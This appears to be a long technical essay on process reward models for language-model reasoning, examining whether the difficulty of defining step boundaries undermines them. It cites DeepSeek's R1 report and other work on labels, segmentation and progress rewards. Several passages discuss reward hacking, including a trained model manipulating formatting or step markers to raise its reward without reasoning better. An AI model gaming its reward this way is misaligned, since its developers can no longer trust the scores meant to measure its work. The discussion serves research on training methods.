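# Whether the Difficulty of Defining Steps Undermines Process Reward Models

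## Process reward models and how their steps are marked

A process reward model (PRM) scores each intermediate step of the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers. Its usual counterpart, the outcome reward, depends only on whether the final answer is right. Developers use both to separate good reasoning from bad, either to choose among several attempts at a hard problem or to train the model further. A step is whatever stretch of text receives one score. This definition leaves open where a step begins and ends, and DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of the R1 reasoning model, has objected that nobody can reliably identify those boundaries in general reasoning.

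A small problem shows what the two rewards return. The task is to find the average test score in a class of 30 students, where 20 score 80, 8 score 90 and 2 score 100. The answer is 84. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) includes a failed attempt by a GPT-4-based model that solves this problem 93.5% of the time. The table condenses the attempt to five lines and shows two kinds of label beside them. The counts in the last column are invented for illustration.

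| Line | Solution | Human judgment | Continuations from here that reach 84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The average is the total of the scores divided by 30. | correct | 8 of 8 |
| 2 | The total is 80 × 20 + 90 × 8 + 100 × 2. | correct | 8 of 8 |
| 3 | That equals 80 × 21 + 90 × 8 + 100. | wrong | 3 of 8 |
| 4 | So the total is 1,680 + 720 + 100 = 2,500. | no label | 1 of 8 |
| 5 | The average is 2,500 ÷ 30 = 83.33. | no label | 0 of 8 |

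Line 3 turns one of the two scores of 100 into an 80, so the total comes out 20 points short. An outcome reward returns a single 0 for the whole attempt and would return the same 0 if every line were nonsense. A PRM returns five scores, ideally high after lines 1 and 2 and low after line 3. The PRM that Lightman and colleagues trained caught this mistake. To rank whole solutions, they multiplied the step scores, which gives the PRM's estimate of the probability that every step is correct. If the first three lines score 0.99, 0.98 and 0.05, the solution's score is below 0.05 whatever the last two scores are.

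An outcome reward can also credit a solution that reaches the right answer through bad steps. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts check solutions by open models from that year. Among solutions with correct answers, they found errors in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level set.

*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) gives a formal definition under which an outcome reward model is a trivial process reward model (PRM), one that treats the entire trace (the written reasoning on a problem) as a single step. On that view, anyone who builds a PRM has to decide how finely to divide the trace into steps.

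### Two meanings of a step score

The human judgments in the table follow the rules of PRM800K, the dataset that Lightman and colleagues released with their study. It holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems. Annotators marked each step positive, neutral or negative, where negative meant incorrect or unreasonable. The detailed instructions reserved "positive" for steps that were correct and also moved the solution forward, so the labels already measured slightly more than correctness. In most of the dataset, annotators stopped at the first negative step, which is why lines 4 and 5 have no label. Stopping there is sensible because line 4 does correct arithmetic on a wrong expression, so it could reasonably be called either correct or incorrect.

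Human labels are expensive, and *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced them with a different quantity, defining a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To measure this, Wang, Li and colleagues gave a model the problem and the solution up to that step (the prefix), had it complete the solution eight times, and checked the final answers. Each completion is a rollout. The "soft" label is the fraction of rollouts that succeed, which is 3/8 for line 3. The "hard" label is 1 if at least one succeeds and 0 if none does, so line 3 gets a 1. The rollouts estimate the prefix value, which is the probability that a given model, continuing from the prefix, reaches a correct answer. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines a step's quality as that probability.

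The two labels conflict on line 3. The annotator correctly marks it as wrong, but its hard rollout label is good because three of the eight continuations account for the missing 20 points and correct the sum. Conversely, a sound opening to a very hard problem can receive a 0 because the model completing it fails all eight times.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, produced hard rollout labels for PRM800K solutions with seven completing models. The labels matched the human ones on only 61% to 67% of steps, and larger models did not do reliably better. When a second model discarded the rollouts that had succeeded by retracting the step being labelled, agreement rose to between 67% and 71%, so recovery from errors explains only part of the gap. The labels also depend on which model completes the solutions. Yang, He and colleagues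 (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, labelled the same 1,000 solutions with two completing models and got identical labels on 79% of the steps, with less agreement on longer solutions.

Which meaning is better depends on the test. The standard test for finding errors is ProcessBench, which contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems. For each solution, a verifier must return the number of the first wrong step, counting from zero, or −1 if there is none. The correct response for the class-average solution is 2. The verifier's score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on solutions with an error and its accuracy on solutions without one. A verifier that accepts every solution gets 0% on the first group and 100% on the second, so its F1 is 0.

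Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained PRMs on both kinds of label in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. The PRM trained on 264,000 human-labelled samples reached an average F1 of 56.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 40.1 for the one trained on 860,000 rollout-labelled samples. When they used the PRMs to pick one of eight finished solutions, the rollout-trained PRM did slightly better, with 65.9% correct against 64.9%. The two datasets cover different problems, so label type may not explain the whole difference, but the pattern makes sense because human labels teach a PRM to find mistakes, while rollout labels teach it to predict whether a solution will reach the right answer.

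How step scores should be combined depends on what they mean. Multiplying them is reasonable if each score is the probability that one step is correct. Prefix values already account for later steps, so multiplying them counts the same risk repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues found that for rollout-trained PRMs, using only the last step's score worked better.

More recent work tries to label the steps after a mistake. Yang and colleagues count a later step as wrong if it builds on the error and as correct if it fixes the error or starts a sound new approach. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, estimate the probability that each step breaks a valid line of reasoning and the probability that it repairs an invalid one. Under either scheme, a solution can go wrong at line 3 and be correct again by line 5.

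How much the placement of step boundaries matters depends on what a step's mark means. A prefix value exists after every word, since one can stop the text anywhere and run continuations from there. Correctness applies only to text that asserts something, and a carelessly placed boundary may produce a step that doesn't.

### Where the boundaries come from

In practice, a PRM needs step boundaries that software can find. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the PRM usually reads the whole text but trains only on its predictions at the tokens that end a step, such as a double line break. (Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write.) *TRACES* (Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule formally, defining a step as the text between one occurrence of a chosen delimiter and the next. It also calls the definition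 of a reasoning step "a non-trivial problem" and notes that definitions vary with the model, the task and the purpose of the research. The formal rule leaves that problem open because researchers still have to choose the delimiter.

Line breaks are the most common way to mark steps. Lightman and colleagues avoided much of the difficulty by first training their generator to write one step per line. Zhang and colleagues split solutions at double line breaks, which the models already tended to use. But in preparing ProcessBench, the most widely used test of step verification, Zheng and colleagues found that some solutions broke into many short, incomplete fragments, while others packed several logical moves into one long paragraph. Before giving the solutions to annotators, they removed all the line breaks and had a language model (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct) insert new ones.

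A developer can also split answers into steps at written labels, such as "Step 1" and "Step 2", or at headings. *ExpRL* (2026) splits them at the "###" headings that its base model already used, a choice its appendix describes as mainly practical.

In *StepWiser*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) object that steps marked by numbered labels or double line breaks often cannot stand alone. In one of their examples, the line-break rule produces a "step" that reads only "Similarly, for the second term, we have:", with the equation in the next step. Nobody can judge such a fragment correct or incorrect. One can still run rollouts from it, but they will mostly measure the lines before it.

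Cutting after a fixed number of tokens is the crudest method because it ignores content. *Believe Your Model* (2026) compares windows of 256 to 2,048 tokens with single line breaks, double line breaks and cuts at points where the model is unsure of its next token. Double line breaks worked best for checking a model's confidence during generation, which was the paper's purpose, while cuts at every uncertain token made the steps too short. This result applies to one method of checking confidence and may not carry over to PRMs.

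The most elaborate approach is to have the reasoning model mark its own steps. Xiong and colleagues set rules that a step should serve one purpose and hold together logically, and that a new step should begin when the work enters a new phase, such as moving from solving to checking. They had a language model divide sample solutions by these rules, then trained their reasoning model on the divided solutions so that it writes opening and closing tags around each step as it works. They report no loss in its performance. Yang and colleagues did something similar with about 2,000 re-divided samples.

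Larger steps also reduce the computation needed for labelling, because every step needs its own set of rollouts. A rule that doubles the number of steps roughly doubles the number of rollouts. Yang and colleagues used about 23,000 hours on A100 graphics processors to label close to a million steps with eight rollouts each.

### Choosing answers and training models

The simplest use of a PRM is best-of-N sampling, in which the PRM scores N solutions to a problem and selects the one with the highest score. Lightman and colleagues tested their PRM this way in 2023. Picking from 1,860 solutions per problem, it chose a correct one for 78.2% of 500 test problems, and it beat both an outcome reward model and a majority vote among the answers at every N they tried. Later PRMs have not always had this advantage. In the first trials by Zhang and colleagues, none of three PRMs choosing among eight solutions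 beat the majority vote, which scored 66.2%. A PRM of the same size reached 67.6% only after they limited the training data to samples on which rollouts and a judging model agreed on where the error was.

Guided search applies the scores earlier. The generator proposes several candidates for the next step, the search keeps the one the PRM scores highest, and the generator continues from there. Step boundaries therefore also determine when the search chooses between candidates.

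The other main use is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces attempts at a task and training makes attempts with higher rewards more likely. An outcome reward gives one number per attempt, which may be useless on a hard problem. Gan and colleagues point out that popular methods compare attempts within a group, so if every attempt fails, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing. A PRM can still score the failed attempts differently. Wang and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model at the end of each step and raised its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 77.9% to 84.1%. Rewarding it only at the end of the solution raised its accuracy to 81.8%.

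The difficulty of defining steps affects these uses differently. In best-of-N, the solutions are already written and the generator does not change. If the line breaks divide a solution poorly, a developer can have another model divide it again before scoring, as Zheng and colleagues did for their benchmark. Bad boundaries can still distort the ranking, and Lightman and colleagues note that multiplying step scores slightly disfavours solutions with more steps. But the only harm is that a worse solution may be chosen from the existing ones.

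In reinforcement learning, the model being trained writes the line breaks, headings or tags that determine how it is rewarded. Training favours whatever raises the reward, and changing the formatting may be an easier way to raise it than reasoning better. Raising the reward without getting better at the task is known as reward hacking. PRMs are vulnerable to it even when step boundaries are not the problem. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, found that it began quickly when they trained models against a PRM built on human step labels. Letting the model control the step boundaries gives it another way to raise the reward without improving.

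## The objection as DeepSeek and other developers state it

DeepSeek stated the objection in its January 2025 report on R1, in a short passage about methods that had failed. R1 learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning with outcome rewards, but DeepSeek had also tried PRMs early in the project and gave three reasons why they disappointed. First, it is "challenging to explicitly define a fine-grain step in general reasoning". Second, it is hard to determine whether an intermediate step is correct, since labels from models may be poor and labels from people do not scale. Third, a learned PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computation and complicates the whole training process.

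Others often leave out the rest of the passage when they cite it. DeepSeek calls PRMs a reasonable method and says they are good at reranking finished answers and assisting guided search. In large-scale reinforcement learning, however, it found their advantages limited compared with the added computation. It also says its failures do not imply that the methods it tried cannot produce effective reasoning models, so citing DeepSeek as proof that step rewards cannot work overstates its claim.

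The same report says that DeepSeek also failed with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many partial solutions and so needs answers broken into parts. DeepSeek prompted the model to write tags marking its reasoning steps. It attributes the failure to the enormous number of possible continuations and the difficulty of training a model to judge partial solutions, and it reports no trouble with the tags. The tags may still have fallen in bad places, but DeepSeek had a way to divide answers into steps, and the difficulty it describes was in judging them.

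### The argument in premises

DeepSeek leaves one premise unstated, the first in this list. With it included, the argument runs as follows.

1. A PRM can score reasoning step by step only if something divides the trace into steps.
2. It is hard to give an explicit definition of a fine-grained step that holds for general reasoning.
3. Even with the steps given, it is hard to judge whether each one is correct, because models label unreliably and people cannot label enough.
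4. Training a model against a learned PRM leads to reward hacking, and retraining the PRM costs computation and complicates the process.
5. In DeepSeek's experiments with large-scale reinforcement learning, the benefits of a PRM were limited compared with its computational cost.

Therefore, PRMs are a poor choice for large-scale reinforcement learning on general reasoning.

The small improvement DeepSeek observed relative to the added computation would support this conclusion even if everyone agreed on what a step is. The difficulty of defining steps is one of three explanations for that result, and its effect would be indirect. Vague boundaries could make the scores less accurate, so that the same computation yields less improvement, or they could produce many tiny steps that all need labels and scores. DeepSeek does not say whether either happened.

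A reward model can work even if no one can define the unit it scores. Lightman and colleagues had no theory of steps when they trained their generator to write one per line, and their PRM still beat an outcome reward model at choosing among solutions. Some people argue that PRMs are unworkable simply because steps are undefined, which wrongly assumes that a definition is necessary. Whether a given rule for dividing traces is good enough for a given use has to be tested, and success in choosing among finished solutions does not show that the rule is good enough for reinforcement learning.

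### Four claims in one

"Steps cannot be defined" can mean at least four things: that step boundaries are arbitrary, that a single step is not correct or incorrect on its own, that no rule for defining steps carries over from one subject to another, or that labeling steps well costs too much. Evidence against one of these claims may not count against the others.

The claim that boundaries are arbitrary has the most support in the literature. Belkhiter and colleagues looked for an agreed definition of a reasoning step and found none. They see problems with most of the rules in use. Single tokens and sentences are too small for mathematics, where one step often takes several sentences. Special markers that the model writes as it generates the text add tokens, and they are unreliable because models have not learned to write them. Dividing the text where the model is uncertain often splits steps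 between equations. If a model divides the text instead, the result depends on that model.

After describing these difficulties, Belkhiter and colleagues use line breaks to separate steps, largely because other recent work does. They wanted to detect when a model has moved from building an answer to checking it, and to stop it there. Using these steps, they cut token use by 20% to 50% on standard benchmarks at comparable accuracy. This is only indirect evidence about PRMs, since they were not training one, but it shows that a unit nobody can justify in principle may be good enough for a particular job.

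In *AdaptiveStep*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a more specific objection to line breaks. They found that models are especially confident there, so splitting at line breaks tends to miss the points where the model is choosing between alternatives. They instead split the text at tokens to which the model gave a low probability, setting the threshold so that about 2% of tokens become boundaries. They chose that figure because they cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman for the idea that deep thinking makes up 2% of human thinking, so the boundaries still depend on an arbitrary choice.

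An arbitrary boundary does harm only if moving it changes something that matters. In the solution about the class average, line 2 sets up the sum correctly and line 3 miscopies it. If a different rule joined these lines into one step, a human annotator would have to mark the whole step wrong although half of it is right, and the correct response on ProcessBench would change from 2 to 1. The rollout label at the end of line 3 would not change, since the text up to that point is the same. A PRM trained on human judgments is therefore more exposed to this problem than one trained on rollouts, though the second PRM would lose its separate score for line 2.

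The claim that a piece of reasoning may have no correctness of its own is a more fundamental objection, because moving the step boundaries may not resolve it. Belkhiter and colleagues built a taxonomy of 13 kinds of step from the traces of two reasoning models, including restating the problem, exploring an approach and "self-talk". A sentence such as "Let me try another approach" cannot be false, though it can be wise or wasteful. Even the purpose of a step can be unclear. When they had several models classify the same 1,000 steps, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. GPT-4o-mini's agreement with two open models was lower, at 0.46 and 0.39. Every model classified steps with the same boundaries, so the choice of boundaries does not explain the disagreement.

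DeepSeek's second complaint, that the correctness of a step is hard to determine, differs from the claim that it is undefined. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains one source of the difficulty. As problems approach olympiad level, annotators struggle to tell a subtle error from a valid but unfamiliar move, and may mark good reasoning wrong because they cannot follow it. Perfect step boundaries would not solve this problem. The claim that correctness is undefined also does not apply to PRMs that predict prefix values, because a prefix has a value even when it ends with "Let me try another approach".

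DeepSeek's phrase "in general reasoning" fits best with the claim that no rule for dividing reasoning into steps works across subjects. Zheng and colleagues develop this point in their survey, mainly through code. A new line in a mathematical derivation often marks some logical progress, but code is nested and its parts depend on each other. The opening line of a loop, for example, means little until the body is written. Scoring after every line interrupts the syntax and adds noise, while scoring only after whole functions loses most of the detail a PRM is meant to provide. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the field has no principled way to determine where a "logical thought" begins and ends, so PRMs penalise valid partial steps that a rule has cut off at an awkward point. They also expect PRMs to transfer between subjects less well than outcome reward models, since each new subject may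 need its own definition of a step.

This is probably the fullest statement of the objection outside DeepSeek's report, but it relies on examples. Zheng and colleagues do not measure how often awkward cuts cause wrong scores, or how much accuracy is lost. Other work suggests that a single rule can at least be applied in more than one subject. Liu and colleagues, who share the worry about subjects where rules are hard to write, used the same confidence-based procedure to build PRMs for mathematics and for programming. Xiong and colleagues gave their segmenting model rules about purpose, cohesion and transitions, none of which is specific to mathematics, although the examples they attach are mathematical.

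Outcome rewards would also fail a standard that required a definition covering all reasoning. DeepSeek says that its preferred rewards, which check an answer by rule or have a model compare it with a reference, work for tasks with well-defined, concise answers. They generalise poorly to open-ended writing, where correctness is a matter of judgment. DeepSeek still used outcome rewards on tasks where it could trust them. A developer could likewise restrict PRMs to subjects where some rule for defining steps works tolerably.

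The last claim is that good marking is possible but too expensive. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) calls annotation cost the bottleneck for PRMs. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, likewise say the central challenge is getting reliable step labels without exhaustive human annotation. Neither paper attributes the problem to step boundaries. Zheng and colleagues note that solutions average 7.1 steps in ProcessBench and 13.4 in PRMBench, another test of error detection. At those lengths, labelling every step takes several times as many labels as labelling only the outcome.

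Traces from reasoning models are far longer. Belkhiter and colleagues gave problems from AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, to a 14-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs. Its traces, split at line breaks, averaged 469 steps of about 28 tokens each. Labelling every step with eight rollouts, as *Math-Shepherd* did, would take about 3,750 rollouts per trace.

Almost all of this cost comes from the labels. Finding a line break takes almost no computation, and teaching a model to mark its own steps, as Xiong and colleagues did, is mostly a one-time expense. Marking boundaries becomes expensive when experts have to do it by hand, which Liu and colleagues give as a reason to automate the work. An objection about cost is weaker than one about definition, because cheaper methods can resolve it. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* itself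 offers a per-token reward that needs no training or step labels, only a pass through a second model.

DeepSeek's sentence about steps supports only some of these claims. "Fine-grain" suggests that step boundaries are arbitrary, and "general" suggests that no rule for defining steps works across subjects. DeepSeek lists the difficulty and cost of judging correctness separately, so reading them into the sentence about definition would count them twice.

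The researchers who take the definition problem most seriously still want to build PRMs. Xiong and colleagues call defining a step "a key challenge" and respond with a model that segments its own reasoning. Liu and colleagues, citing DeepSeek, say that the limitations of PRMs and the cost of building them have held back adoption, then propose a better way to divide reasoning into steps. Zheng and colleagues suggest learned boundary markers or PRMs that score lines and larger blocks together. They also raise the possibility of replacing separate steps with a critic that monitors the model's internal states and intervenes when the reasoning goes off course. This last proposal concedes the most to DeepSeek because it supervises the process without dividing it into steps.

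### What other developers report

Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released its own reasoning model in the same month as R1. *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports strong results without a PRM and argues that stepwise credit can discourage useful mistakes, an objection that doesn't depend on where steps begin and end. Suppose a model has written part of a solution and can either continue directly to the answer or make an error. A perfect estimate of the chance of success would be lower after the error, so standard training would discourage the model from making it. But if the model goes on to notice the error and recover, the attempt is worth learning from, because long reasoning depends on trial and correction. A reward for the final answer lets the model learn from such attempts.

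Kimi Team and colleagues direct this argument at value functions, models that estimate future reward from a partial solution. It applies equally to a PRM that predicts prefix values, which are the same quantity. Solving the definition problem would not answer the argument, because it applies even to a PRM that gives perfect scores at perfectly chosen boundaries. One weakness of the argument is that an outcome reward encourages the error along with the recovery. A step reward that gave credit for repairing a mistake, along the lines Gan and colleagues propose, might encourage the recovery without encouraging the error.

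The more recent *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives another reason for avoiding learned rewards. The software company JetBrains trained its Mellum 2 model with reinforcement learning only on tasks where a program can check the result. This avoids a separate reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal", meaning that errors in the reward could outweigh what the model should be learning. The report is contrasting this approach with reinforcement learning from human feedback, so the remark concerns learned rewards in general, not PRMs specifically.

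The groups that tried to reproduce R1 made similar choices. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, survey these efforts and find that they mostly reward correct answers, sometimes with additional rewards for format or length. They say the groups prefer such rule-based rewards because of the risk of reward hacking. But they also list step-level rewards as a promising direction, because outcome-based training does little to capture intermediate reasoning. *VeriGate* (2026), a paper on adding step scores to reinforcement learning, describes PRMs as potentially biased, miscalibrated and open to reward hacking. It assumes that process supervision is useful and focuses on how to add it without losing the reliability of outcome checks.

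None of these four sources cites the difficulty of defining a step as its reason for caution. This is only weak evidence that the problem is minor, because a developer that never trains a PRM would not encounter bad step boundaries, and a technical report seldom explains every method the developer left out. The omission does suggest that more developers share DeepSeek's worries about label quality and reward hacking than its worry about defining steps.

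DeepSeek's account deserves weight because few organisations had run reinforcement learning on reasoning at that scale. It establishes that a capable developer tried PRMs, judged that their benefits did not justify the added computation, and built a strong model without them. It cannot show which of the three limits led to that judgement. To find out, DeepSeek would have had to vary the rule for dividing traces into steps while keeping the labelling method, the PRM's architecture and the training procedure fixed, and it published no such comparison. It also did not publish how it divided the traces in its PRM trials, how much the PRM improved results or how much computation it added.

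Model size is another possible explanation for the PRM's failure. DeepSeek says that it began the project with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, whose AIME scores reinforcement learning consistently failed to improve, and that it saw substantial gains only after moving to larger models. It also places the PRM trials in the early stages but does not say which models it used. If it used the small ones, the PRM may have failed on models that outcome rewards were also failing to improve.

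DeepSeek continued to evaluate how models reason. According to the survey by Yang and colleagues, the company trained a verifier for DeepSeekMath-V2, a later model that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, to assess whether the proofs are correct, complete and rigorous.

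## What theory says a step has to be

A PRM that predicts prefix values places few requirements on what counts as a step. The prefix ending at any token has a value, so a developer can estimate values wherever is convenient, and a step is the text between two consecutive estimates.

Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, applies this idea to single tokens. An ordinary reward model learns only from its output at the last token of a response, so its earlier outputs are mostly noise. Nikulkov trains the output at every token to approximate the expected final score given the text up to that token. The training adds two penalties, one on the gap between each output and the final score and one on jumps between neighbouring tokens. Neither penalty needs step boundaries. An ordinary 32-billion-parameter reward model picked the better of two responses 60.1% of the time when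 given only the first half of each, compared with 88.9% for the retrained version. In one example, a response lists the first ten Fibonacci numbers but has 10 instead of 8. The score drops sharply at the wrong number and partly recovers over the correct numbers that follow.

The method's expected score depends on which model writes the rest, and Nikulkov cautions that it does not measure the quality of the prefix in itself. An 8-billion-parameter version trained on mathematics problems with only outcome labels reached an average F1 of 44.9 on ProcessBench, against 78.3 for a much larger PRM trained on step labels. Changes in the score from one token to the next may also be too noisy to use in reinforcement learning, so Nikulkov suggests adding them up over sentences or steps. This is a reason to have steps, but any stretch of text long enough to average out the noise could serve as one.

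### Rewarding the change in value

The natural step reward to build from prefix values is the change in value over the step, often called progress. Suppose the value is 0.5 at the start of a stretch of reasoning and then 0.6, 0.2 and 0.9 at the next three boundaries. The table shows what happens to three kinds of reward when one boundary is removed.

| Reward for each step | All boundaries kept | Boundary at 0.6 removed | Boundary at 0.2 removed |
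|---|---|---|---|
| Change in value | +0.1, −0.4, +0.7 (sum 0.4) | −0.3, +0.7 (sum 0.4) | +0.1, +0.3 (sum 0.4) |
| Value at the end of the step | 0.6, 0.2, 0.9 (sum 1.7) | 0.2, 0.9 (sum 1.1) | 0.6, 0.9 (sum 1.5) |
| Pass if more than 70% of the value remains | pass, fail, pass | fail, pass | pass, pass |

The changes always add up to 0.4, because each middle value is added once and subtracted once, leaving only the last value minus the first. The boundaries still affect how detailed the reward is. Without the boundary at 0.6, the good first move is part of a step that scores −0.3, and training on that score would discourage the good move along with the mistake. Poor segmentation therefore makes the feedback less precise, but it doesn't change what the model has to achieve to earn the highest total.

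Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove a general version of this in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*. They study the advantage, which is how much better an action is than what a given model would do on average from the same point. When the action just adds text and the only reward comes at the end, the advantage is the change in prefix value. A model that maximises its total advantage also maximises the original reward, whichever model's continuations define the values. Maximising raw values does not guarantee this, and they construct a problem in which the best behaviour under raw values earns at least a third less than the maximum reward of 1.

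Raw values work even worse as rewards when step boundaries can move, as the second row of the table shows, because each extra step adds another positive reward. A model that has reached a value of 0.9 could add a line that does nothing and collect 0.9 again, whereas the progress reward for that line would be zero.

These results assume exact values. When the step rewards are only estimates, the bound that Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove on the lost performance grows in proportion to the number of steps, so dividing a trace into more steps can reduce performance. The size of the loss depends on what the PRM learns to predict. If it predicts prefix values and the developer subtracts each one from the next, errors in the middle of a trace cancel when the step rewards are summed, just as the values do. If it predicts each step's reward separately, the errors can add up.

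### Thresholds and products

Many PRMs learn from pass or fail labels, and using a fixed threshold to assign those labels breaks the invariance. One of the labelling rules in StepWiser, the self-segmenting method of Xiong and colleagues, marks a step as bad if the value falls to 70% or less of what it was before. If a trace's value declines from 1.0 to 0.8, then 0.64, then 0.512, each of the three steps keeps 80% of the value and passes, but the same text treated as a single step keeps 51.2% and fails.

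The opposite error can also occur. In the last column of the table, the drop from 0.6 to 0.2 falls within a step that ends at 0.9, so it is missed and both steps pass.

The problem comes from applying one cut-off to steps of different sizes. The ratios themselves are consistent, since 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is 0.512 however the text is divided. A more lenient cut-off for longer steps would fix the slow-decline case, though a large gain could still hide a large loss. *Math-Shepherd* avoids this problem with its hard labels because it applies their threshold at a single point, regardless of how the text before that point is divided.

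Multiplying step scores raises a similar difficulty. If a PRM gives every step 0.98, a 10-step solution scores 0.82 and a 150-step solution scores 0.05. The low score is right if the 150 steps are real inferences, each with a 2% chance of being wrong, but it is an artefact if they are the same 10 inferences with more line breaks.

In probability theory, the product of the step scores need not depend on where the boundaries fall. If each score were the true probability that a step is correct given that everything before it is, merging steps would multiply their probabilities and leave the product unchanged. If the 150 steps were merged into groups of 15, the PRM would have to score each group at about 0.74 to keep the product the same. A PRM that gives about 0.98 to anything without a visible fault, whatever its length, will favour the version with fewer boundaries. Ranking by the lowest step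 score removes most of that bias.

Adding the scores doesn't solve the problem if every step has to be right. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) gives the example of a process with 100 steps, each correct with probability 0.99. The expected number of correct steps is 99, but the chance that all 100 are correct is only about 0.37.

### Correctness after the first error

Scores that measure correctness seem to need well-defined steps more than scores that measure value. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) counts a step as an error if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before. These two tests can disagree after a first mistake, so line 4 of the class-average solution could count as correct or incorrect.

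Gadetsky and colleagues respond by training a PRM to locate the first error. Their training objective uses only the steps up to and including that error, so it leaves out the disputed steps that follow. Jia, Fang and colleagues also avoid having to judge those steps, by labelling prefixes instead. A prefix gets a 1 if it contains an error and a 0 if it doesn't. The labels after the five lines of the class-average solution are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. The fourth label depends only on whether the text up to the end of line 4 contains an error, which it plainly does, so nobody has to decide whether line 4 itself is correct.

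This change also makes correctness much less sensitive to segmentation. Joining lines 2 and 3 removes one label and leaves 0, 1, 1, 1. The labels now locate the error less precisely, but the remaining ones haven't changed, because each depends only on the text before it. A boundary must still come at the end of a claim. If a cut in line 3 fell after "80 × 2", the next character could turn the number into the correct 20 or the mistaken 21, so the prefix would be neither sound nor flawed. This requirement is much weaker than having to define a step of reasoning. In practice, Jia, Fang and colleagues use double line breaks as boundaries.

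Their training method brings back some of the dependence. It trains the PRM on final answers alone, on the principle that a solution is wrong exactly when at least one of its prefixes is flawed. They first took the highest error probability among the prefixes as the probability that the whole solution is wrong, but the PRM then gave nearly zero error probability to every prefix except the last, which is enough to predict the outcome by itself. They switched to a weighted average in which prefixes with higher error probabilities count for more, and a setting called the temperature controls how much more.

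The weighted average depends on how many steps a solution is divided into. Suppose a PRM correctly outputs 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 for the class-average solution. At a temperature of 1, which the main experiments use, the weighted average is 0.80. If someone divided the sound opening into 20 steps instead of two, the average would fall to 0.29, even though the PRM would still be right about every prefix. At a temperature of 0.2, the two averages are above 0.99 and about 0.96, so a low temperature largely removes the effect. The paper's solutions usually have fewer than a few dozen steps, and Jia, Fang and colleagues say they do not know whether the method works with hundreds.

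Within that range it does well. The 7-billion-parameter PRM reached an average F1 of 40.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 38.1 for the best of the other methods they tested. In a cleaner experiment, they took solutions from PRM800K and labeled each only by whether it contained any error. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these labels scored 64.3, close to the same model trained on the human step labels, which also show where the errors are.

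Final answers are a less reliable guide to whether a solution contains an error. Jia, Fang and colleagues simulated this unreliability by replacing up to 20% of their sound solutions with flawed ones still labelled sound, and the F1 fell only to 62.0. Among solutions with correct answers, ProcessBench's annotators found that the share with flaws was within that range for grade-school problems but about half for olympiad problems.

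### Reasoning that corrects itself

Labelling prefixes works because an error, once made, stays in the text, but reasoning models often go back and correct themselves. Suppose the class-average attempt had continued after line 4 with "Wait, there are two scores of 100, so the total is 1,600 + 720 + 200 = 2,520, and the average is 84." The text still contains the mistake from line 3, so every later prefix keeps its label of 1, including the one that ends in the correct answer. A PRM trained on these labels would not reward the correction, whereas the prefix value would rise from about 1/8 to nearly 1.

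In an appendix, Jia, Fang and colleagues sketch a fix. They represent the reasoning so far as a graph whose points are premises and conclusions, with arrows from each claim to those derived from it. A retraction deletes the claims it withdraws. What remains is rewritten as a solution without backtracking, and the PRM judges only that. A step that lowers the estimated probability of error has improved the reasoning, and one that raises it has introduced or worsened an error. In the example, the miscopied sum and everything built on it would be deleted, and the corrected solution would count as sound.

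This is the right thing to measure, but the paper offers it only as a concept and doesn't test it on self-correcting traces. Measuring it would require working out which claims in each trace have been retracted. "Wait" might introduce a retraction, a second check of a correct result, or a new approach that doesn't retract the old one. The graph also needs separate claims as its points, which brings back a version of the segmentation problem, since someone must decide whether "the total is 2,520, and the average is 84" is one claim or two. The objection therefore keeps much of its force for correctness in long, self-correcting reasoning.

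### Whether outcome labels are enough

If a model could learn as much from outcome labels as from step labels, nobody would need to define a step to train it. The main theorem of Jia, Rakhlin and Xie comes close to showing that it can. They consider a fixed collection of traces, each with H steps, in which every step has a hidden reward and the learner sees only the total. Their method fits a function that assigns each step a reward so that the sums match the observed totals as closely as possible, then treats those estimates as if they were measured step rewards. Estimating a new model's performance to within ε takes on the order of H³ × C / ε² traces, ignoring logarithmic terms.

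C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, across all combinations of a situation and an action, of how often the new model reaches that combination to how often the model that produced the data did. If C is moderate, learning from outcomes needs at most a factor polynomial in H more data than learning from step rewards.

The result is surprising because an estimate could match the total while giving one step too much and another too little. The proof relies on traces crossing. If many traces pass through the same situation but begin and end differently, errors that cancel in one trace will show up in another.

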